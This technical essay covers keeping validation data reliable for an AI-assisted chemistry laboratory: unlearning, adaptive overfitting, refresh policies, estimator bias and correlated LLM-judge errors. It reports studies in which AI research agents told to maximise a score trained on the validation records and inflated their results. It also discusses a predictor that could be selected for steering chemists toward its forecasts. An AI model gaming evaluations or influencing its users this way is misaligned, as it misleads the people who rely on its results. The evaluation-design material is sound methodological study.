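Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining it. The benchmark for success is retraining from scratch on the remaining data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this exact unlearning and notes that its cost often makes it impractical. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

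Methods that need less computation than full retraining have not been shown to replace it. *Position* (2026) argues that the term "unlearning" should be reserved for methods whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a retrained model. Many current tests check only whether the model still gives the deleted answer, so a model that retains the information can pass by not outputting it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* makes the same criticism and adds that unlearning can damage closely related knowledge without a general test detecting it. For the laboratory, removing six experiments could make the estimator worse on similar compounds.

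A likelihood estimator has to return a probability for every outcome, so withholding an answer can't repair a leak. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supposedly deleted information can be recovered from a model's logits, the raw numbers from which it calculates its probabilities. The recovery required neither further training nor access to the model's internal workings. The laboratory would use these same outputs to compare theories.

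Results are more favourable for small models. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) describes a method that removed the effect of bad training points from a classifier on an artificial dataset with two classes. Accuracy stayed at 100% however many bad points the team had added. But a straight line can separate these two classes, and accuracy does not measure whether the probabilities are right.

The paper also counts a record as forgotten if its score on certain tests falls below that of a retrained model. That may be acceptable for privacy, but it would distort a validation check. If a clean estimator gives an outcome a probability of 0.8 under the good theory and the unlearned estimator gives it 0.3, the good theory's log-likelihood on that record is 0.98 nats too low.

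A laboratory with a small estimator and 12,000 records has little reason to risk unlearning, since it can retrain the estimator. To check whether unlearning had worked, it would need a retrained model for comparison, and it could use that model instead.

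## Reusing, retiring and replacing validation data

A validation set can become unreliable even if none of its records enter training. Suppose an evaluator tells the laboratory's developers every week how well the latest theory predicted the 60 held-out experiments. The developers drop theories that scored badly, ask the generator for variations on those that scored well, and keep whichever version of the estimator gave the best results. After a few months, the surviving theories fit those 60 experiments partly by luck. Searching the training files will not reveal this leakage through feedback, and a provenance record will show it only if it also includes the scores that people read.

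### What repeated checks do to a score

Take as a theory's score the share of validation outcomes it predicts correctly. The 60 experiments carry about as much information as 117 independent records, so for a theory that is right half the time the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 117), or 4.6 percentage points. A single theory's score is as likely to be too high as too low. The best of several scores is probably too high, because luck helped the winner to win. If the theories are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner looks better than it is by the following amounts on average:

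| Theories tried | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 |

The optimizer's curse arises in the same way from the estimator's errors. But here the luck comes from the validation outcomes, so even a perfect estimator would not remove it.

Real theories make many of the same predictions, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores. If the errors of any two theories have a correlation of 0.9, the excess shrinks to 2.2 points for ten theories and 4.7 for a thousand.

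Repeated feedback can also inflate a validation score more than picking the best of many candidates does. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and see their scores. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each guess kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 117 independent outcomes and 100 random submissions, the combined prediction would score about 70%, compared with about 62% for the best single guess. On new records, the combined prediction would be right only half the time. A theory generator that keeps recombining parts of high-scoring theories could inflate its scores in a similar way without anyone intending it.

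### The reusable holdout

An answer that only confirms what the developers already expected reveals very little about the validation data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built an algorithm called Thresholdout on this observation. The evaluator first chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget of corrections. For each theory that the developers submit, the algorithm then does the following:

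1. It computes the theory's average score on the training data and on the validation data.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, give or take some noise, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the validation score with noise added and deducts one correction from the budget.
4. Once the budget is empty, it stops answering.

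The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much an output can depend on any one record. With enough data, every answer is likely to be within a chosen margin of the theory's true score, however the developers picked their queries. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of validation records, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the number of records.

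Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training records and 10,000 validation records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest, which scored over 63% on the validation set. When they ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In a second test, 20 attributes did help predict the label, and the procedure still found a good classifier.

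The laboratory would have to replace the method's training score and raise its threshold. An estimator's scores on its own training data are too high, so comparing them with validation scores would soon use up the corrections. The proof allows any other candidate estimate in place of the training score, and cross-fitted scores would be suitable. The threshold has to exceed ordinary sampling error. With 117 effective records and the experiment's threshold of 4 points, a perfectly accurate candidate estimate would trigger a correction about 39% of the time, even before the added noise. With a threshold of 10 points, it would do so about 3% of the time.

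### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is simpler and adds no noise:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points.
2. Compute the new theory's score on the validation data.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The developers of an unsuccessful theory learn that it was not clearly better, but not how close it came. With steps of 5 points, the published score can rise only about twenty times, so most answers repeat the score already published. The Ladder allows unlimited submissions, but it guarantees an accurate score only for the best theory so far. For *k* submissions and *n* records, its worst-case error grows in proportion to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, while the attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

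A second version needs no step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, measured on the same records. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because the usual theory behind it assumes that submissions do not depend on earlier answers.

### Counting the possible answers

The evaluator can reveal even less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a Ladder that returns a single bit, indicating whether the new model beat the previous best, and fixes the number of queries and improvements in advance. The validation data can affect the next model only through these answers, so for any given sequence of answers, an ordinary error bound applies to that model. The proof then adds up the chances of error over all possible sequences, which are few when few improvements are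 allowed.

The table compares how many independent records the proofs require to keep scores within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The last three rows apply when the developers can use each answer to choose the next theory.

| Procedure | Independent records required |
|---|---|
| One theory, one check | 185 |
| 100 theories, all fixed before the first check | 415 |
| 100 queries, one-bit Ladder, at most 7 improvements | 1,324 |
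| 100 queries, Ladder with rounded scores and the best step size | about 34,000 |
| 100 queries, Thresholdout, budget of 10 corrections | about 14 million |

These figures come from worst-case bounds, and smaller samples may be enough in practice. For a single check, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 9 points with 117 records. Dwork and colleagues ran their experiment with settings too weak for their proof to apply. Still, a laboratory with 60 validation experiments cannot rely on the guarantees of Thresholdout or the original Ladder, and would do better to return one bit and limit the number of questions.

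The same counting works for likelihood ratios. Suppose the evaluator answers at most ten questions of the form "does this theory beat the current one by the required ratio?" and stops after the third yes. There are 175 combinations of a question and the answers that could precede it. Raising the required ratio from 20 to 20 × 175 = 3,500 keeps the chance that any rival beats the true theory by that ratio at 5% or less, provided the true theory's likelihood is exact. Without the stop after the third yes, the required ratio would have to be 20,460.

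A threshold of 3,500 can be reached with few records when the theories differ sharply. If the good theory gives each outcome a probability of 0.8 and the bad one gives it 0.2, the good theory reaches a ratio of 3,500 after about ten independent records on average, compared with five for a ratio of 20. If the theories differ by only a tenth of a bit per record, it takes about 118 records to reach 3,500 and 43 to reach 20, so the full set of 60 experiments would barely be enough.

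*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a fixed benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the system only which modification was accepted, if any, and divides the permitted error rate among all the decision histories that could occur, so the required evidence rises over time. Suppose the overall error rate is 5%, each round has one candidate, and half of the allowance is used for the comparison itself. A candidate that wins on every record where it differs from the current system then needs 8 such records in the first round and, if two changes have already been accepted, 21 in the tenth.

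### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Some experiments have found clear damage. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eleven language models analysed 2,640 simulated trials of treatments with no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis after seeing the results, and then chose which analysis to report. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the trials, where 5% would be expected. Their first analyses, made before they saw any outcome, already found a significant effect in 7.5%, so revising and choosing among analyses accounts for only part of the excess.

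Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and used 50,000 separate records to check which accepted changes were real improvements. Under the acceptance rules of existing systems, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With REUSE, all of them were, and the final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The protection therefore reduced performance very little in this test, though the evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 records.

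In the related task of tuning a model's settings, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed a large collection of benchmark results and found that the harm was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen settings performed worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried.

Other studies have found less damage than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt saw a similar result in a competition with 1,785 usable submissions, where the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

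Bertran and colleagues then let AI research agents run experiments on eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to scores on untouched data. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per query did as well as, or slightly better than, those that saw full scores. When the team gave agents the validation records themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents trained on those records, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data.

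Noisy evaluation can also produce what looks like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents in 30 data-science competitions. When agents scored their own work on changing splits of the data, their average percentile rank went from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits and hidden answers, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The team used one hidden set to guide the search and another to make the final choice, but making that choice with the first set worked almost as well. They conclude that noisy evaluation caused most of the decline seen with changing splits, but add that real overfitting may still appear with more computing power.

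These reassuring results come mostly from large validation sets. The smallest sets in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had 5,000 records, which gives a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Even with independent errors, the best of 50 models would look only about 1.6 points better than it is. The laboratory's standard error is more than six times as large. Its overestimate would also be smaller if the theories were similar or the real differences between them were large, but the laboratory cannot assume either in advance.

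### A refresh policy for the laboratory

A refresh replaces validation data that have been used or exposed with data that no part of the system has seen. The laboratory should write down the rules before the first check:

1. One evaluator outside the development team runs every check, and the whole project shares a single account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows why this matters: the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.
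2. The developers receive a yes or no. The evaluator keeps the exact scores in a sealed log and never releases results for individual records while the set is in use.
3. Each set answers at most ten questions and retires after the third yes.
4. A set retires early if someone outside the evaluation sees its outcomes, or if the laboratory starts working on compounds that the set does not represent. If only a few of its experiments leak, the laboratory can discard those and keep the rest.
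5. Retired validation data may enter training, but they never become validation data again. Training a new estimator without them would not make them fresh, because they have already influenced which theories and methods survived.

Suppose the laboratory runs 20 new experiments a month. One month's results are equivalent to only 39 independent records, with a standard error of 8 points, so it makes sense to collect three months' worth before opening a new set. Before the retired set goes into training, developers can use it for the next three months to choose between trained versions, since nobody will cite those scores as evidence for a theory.

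| Time | Final check | Choosing between versions | Training and generating theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| After 3 months | 60 new | 60 | 240 |
| After 6 months | 60 new | 60 | 300 |
| After 12 months | 60 new | 60 | 420 |

Replacing 20 of the 60 experiments every month would work less well, although it would look smoother. If the developers picked the best of ten theories using the old set, its score was about 7 points too high on average. After one monthly replacement, two thirds of the experiments would still be ones that were used to choose it, so its new score would be about 4.7 points too high on average.

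At each changeover, the evaluator should score the current theories on both the old and the new set, using the same frozen estimator. A much higher score on the old set suggests that repeated use has made that set less reliable, or that the kind of compounds tested has changed. The comparison is crude because the difference in scores between two such sets has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

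New results are harder to seal than old ones because the chemists who run the experiments see the outcomes. Those chemists should not advise on theories until the set is retired, and the laboratory should choose the compounds before the three months begin. The policy also delays learning, since a result enters the training data six to nine months after the measurement.

If that is too slow, the laboratory can use predict-then-train with monthly batches. He and colleagues apply the same timing to the analysis of trials and call the rule Lock Before Reveal. In the trials with no real effect, the rule reduced false positives from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the rate in the models' first analyses. In further tests, its confidence intervals were 17–19% narrower than those obtained by setting aside separate data for the search. The guarantee depends on knowing each subject's probability of receiving the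 treatment, so it does not carry over directly to comparing theories.

### Outcomes observed after deployment

Another problem with new experiments is that people may act on the system's forecasts in ways that help make them true. If the Predictor gives compound 212 a low chance of binding, the chemists may test it at only one concentration and record a failure that a fuller test would have avoided.

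In the 2026 Scientist AI design, developers may add outcomes observed after deployment only to a later run's dataset, and may not use them to choose between checkpoints. Bengio and colleagues also forbid any other training signal that rewards or penalises a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers.

Suppose the laboratory deploys two checkpoints with different teams. The first is right 80% of the time and the second 90%, but only because the second's forecasts lead the chemists to avoid difficult compounds. If the laboratory kept the second for its accuracy, it would be selecting for influence on the chemists.

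For fresh validation data, the rules have the following consequences:

| Use of new results | Status under the 2026 design |
|---|---|
| Reporting how accurate a deployed version was | Permitted, if the report does not decide which version of the current run survives |
| Adding the results to the dataset for a later run | Permitted |
| Setting aside part of that later dataset before its run starts, to choose between its checkpoints | Permitted |
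| Choosing between checkpoints of the current run by their accuracy after deployment | Forbidden |
| Updating a deployed version on each month's outcomes within the same run | Forbidden |

The laboratory's final check fits these rules if it only reports on a finished estimator and its theories. Retraining after every failure until some version passes is harder to defend. Each failure then gives the laboratory one bit of feedback from outcomes after deployment, and with enough repetitions it is in effect choosing a checkpoint by those outcomes. The laboratory can still withdraw a version that has proved unsafe, but the next version should come from a new run with a dataset and selection rule fixed beforehand.

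The laboratory can also prevent the Predictor's forecasts from influencing how chemists run the new experiments. The evaluator records the forecasts and keeps them sealed until the chemists have entered the outcomes.

This does not help with the choice of compounds, which earlier forecasts may have influenced. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor gains nothing in its current run from manipulating future data, because the dataset is fixed. But the next dataset can still be biased towards compounds that the previous version recommended. Choosing some of each month's compounds at random would give the laboratory a group that no forecast had selected.

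The deployment rules do not limit how often developers may consult a fixed dataset. Developers could therefore compare a thousand checkpoints on the same held-out portion, and the highest-scoring checkpoint's score would be too high. Checkpoints from a single run tend to make similar errors, so the excess would probably be well below 15 points, but the laboratory would still need a query budget and a fresh set for the final check.

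## Errors that separate data do not expose

A fresh validation set rules out fitted noise, memorisation and selection, because its outcomes have not reached any part of the system. It does not rule out errors that the estimator makes on every record, old or new. Suppose the estimator overrates every two-pocket theory by 0.1 nats per record. Over 100 clean records, the error adds up to 10 nats and multiplies the odds in favour of such a theory by about 22,000. Over 200 records it adds up to 20 nats, so adding data makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

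Comparing the estimator's scores on training and validation data would not reveal its bias of 0.1 nats, because the bias affects both scores equally. Cross-fitting would not help much either, since five estimators with the same design and training method would probably share the bias.

Even an estimator that predicts real outcomes perfectly can have such a bias. Say a two-pocket theory states that 59% of bulky compounds bind in acid, when the true rate is 80%. The estimator has learned the true rate from its training data and returns 0.8 even with this theory in its input. On average, it overrates the theory by

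0.8 × ln(0.8/0.59) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.41) ≈ 0.10 nats per record

The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated and its cross-entropy is as low as possible, but it attributes predictions to the theory that the theory does not make. A rival theory that predicts the correct probability of 80% would get the same score, so a hundred records that should favour the rival by 10 nats favour neither theory.

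Bengio and colleagues expect their 2025 design to have the opposite bias, against theories that require a lot of computation. That bias would also affect results on fresh records, because the computation is just as hard there.

### Checking a theory without the estimator

An evaluator can use validation data to compare a theory's stated predictions with the observed outcomes, or to have the estimator score the theory again. Only the first method bypasses the estimator. In the example, the theory predicts 59 bindings in 100 independent tests, but the laboratory observes about 80. The standard error is 4.9 bindings, so the prediction is off by more than four standard errors. The estimator's score does not reveal this discrepancy.

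Many theories do not state a number that anyone can read off. Theory B, for instance, depends on whether the second pocket was open, which nobody recorded. The laboratory then has three options:

1. Simulate the theory. Drawing hidden conditions and outcomes at random is often easy even when the likelihood is intractable. The evaluator can simulate the validation experiments 1,000 times and see whether the real binding rate is unusual among the simulated ones. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) compares new data with a model's predictions in this way, and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) does so with part of the original dataset held out. The analyst chooses which statistic to compare.
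2. Derive a consequence that holds whatever the hidden conditions were. If a second pocket opens in acid, bulky compounds should bind more often in acid than in neutral solution. A chemist can write this down before anyone opens the validation set.
3. Compute the likelihood exactly on a small case. Ten tests with one hidden yes-or-no condition each need a sum of only 1,024 terms. Comparing the exact values with the estimator's, under each theory, can reveal a bias, although larger cases may have biases that small ones lack.

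If none of these is possible, the laboratory should report that the estimator ranks the theory highly, not that the theory has passed a check.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate the second option in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Their system, POPPER, uses language-model agents to turn a general hypothesis into specific tests on data. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of the immune protein interleukin-2, one test checked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. The product was 0.5 after the first test and 2.67 after the second. The third test gave no p-value, and the published figures imply that POPPER counted it as a p-value of 1, which halves the product. After the fourth test the product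 was 30.78, above the 20 needed for a 5% error rate.

The 5% guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, if the gene plays no such role, every test's null hypothesis must be true. Second, the agents' training must be independent of the data. This is the separation discussed throughout, and it is doubtful for well-known public databases. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on the data seen so far. The first assumption is easy to violate because two genes can be active in the same tissues without one regulating the other. But a chemist or biologist can read the proposed test and object to it, whereas a bias inside an estimator is much harder to see.

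### Checking whether the estimator contradicts itself

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over latent statements. If the two answers disagree, something is wrong, and checking for disagreement requires no real outcomes. But both answers use the Predictor's own probabilities, so agreement does not prove that either is right.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured this disagreement in seven current language models on questions with exactly known answers. None of the models was trained for the purpose. The average disagreement ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. In four models, part of the disagreement persisted when Potash reworded the questions. This part varied mostly from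 question to question, so no fixed correction would remove it.

When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they agreed to within 0.1. The laboratory could use these disagreements to decide which of the estimator's scores to examine first. When the disagreement was large, the averaged answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Haiku, so which answer to trust depends on the model.

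Answers that agreed were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, partly because the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers. An estimator that consistently overrates a whole class of theories would pass this test.

### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Comparing stated predictions with outcomes avoids the estimator's errors but not the instrument's. Suppose compounds bind 40% of the time in both acidic and neutral solution, but in acid the instrument records 15% of the non-binding compounds as binding. The recorded rate in acid is then 49%. This 9-point difference appears in the training data, the validation data and every new experiment, and a theory that a pocket opens in acid will seem to explain it.

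Instrument errors could become part of the training target in the 2026 Scientist AI design, because Bengio and colleagues treat direct measurements as facts. Recording "instrument 2 indicated binding" would be safer than recording "the compound bound", because the Predictor could then assign some probability to the instrument being wrong.

Human annotators who all follow one mistaken guideline can introduce the same kind of error, and so can a model that supplies the labels. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae on 76 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap with experts' outlines was 0.897, but their overlap with a second model's outlines was 0.973, because both models had trained partly on the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. In a fairness audit, none of 63 comparisons between patient groups was significant with the expert labels, but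 11 were with the second model's labels.

RewardBench, the test on which the Skywork reward models ranked highly, has a similar weakness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of RewardBench's harder chat questions. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, even if the questions were not in their training data.

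### Judges related to the models they judge

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when the model that judges answers is related to the model that wrote the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other in pairs on two benchmarks.

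The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The final score averages this over both students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, it was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%.

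For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. This does not prove that those judges were fair, because the score depends on differences between the two judges. If both favoured the same style, their shared bias would cancel out.

Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied how the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relationship | Average score |
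|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data from a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When the team had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

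A more recent experiment did not find such a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two models on data generated by Claude for an AI dental hygiene coach. If the data had made a Claude judge more favourable, that judge's scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to its full size. No measure showed this rise in both models. But this method would miss a bias that reached full strength by 1,000 examples.

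This is another reason for the laboratory not to build the theory generator and the estimator from the same base model. The estimator might give higher scores to theories written in a familiar style, even on records that were in neither model's training data. Choosing different base models only partly solves the problem. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge for training and another for evaluation, but acknowledges that the two probably shared pre-training data.

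### Unrelated models with similar errors

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

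Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Whatever its cause, the agreement distorts evaluation when one model judges another by using its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the model under test is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of the model's answers. It also wrongly rejects the 5% that only the model got right, so the model appears to score 64%. If they agreed at the chance rate of one third, the two kinds of error would cancel. In the study, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

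Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

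*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an even stronger correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

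Wrong reference labels could account for part of that correlation, because accurate judges will all seem to err on the same mislabelled items. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on another 4% of items, every judge would appear 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.48. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. Distinguishing shared errors from bad labels requires better labels.

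Statistical corrections need good labels too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected for length on a set of machine-written summaries and made the rankings worse, because human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for both models being compared. For the same reason, the laboratory should measure its estimator's errors separately under theory A and theory B. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

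### Using a second source

The laboratory should record the source of each measurement or label as carefully as the measurement or label itself. For a measurement, it should add the detection method and calibration standard to the instrument's entry in the provenance record. For a label, it should name the annotator and the guidelines, or the model and its base model. The evaluator can then see whether training and validation outcomes depend on the same source, and report each theory's results separately by source.

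Part of the validation data should come from a different source. The laboratory could send the compounds from ten of its 60 validation experiments to an outside laboratory that detects binding by a different method, since a second instrument of the same model might have the same fault. Both laboratories should test the same compounds under the same conditions, because otherwise a difference in results might only reflect a difference in compounds or conditions.

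Suppose 100 of the repeated tests are in acid. With the faulty instrument described above, about nine results would change from binding to non-binding, and few if any would change the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all nine would be from binding to non-binding would be 1 in 512. Both laboratories should also test a few reference compounds known not to bind, because the disagreement does not show which instrument is wrong.
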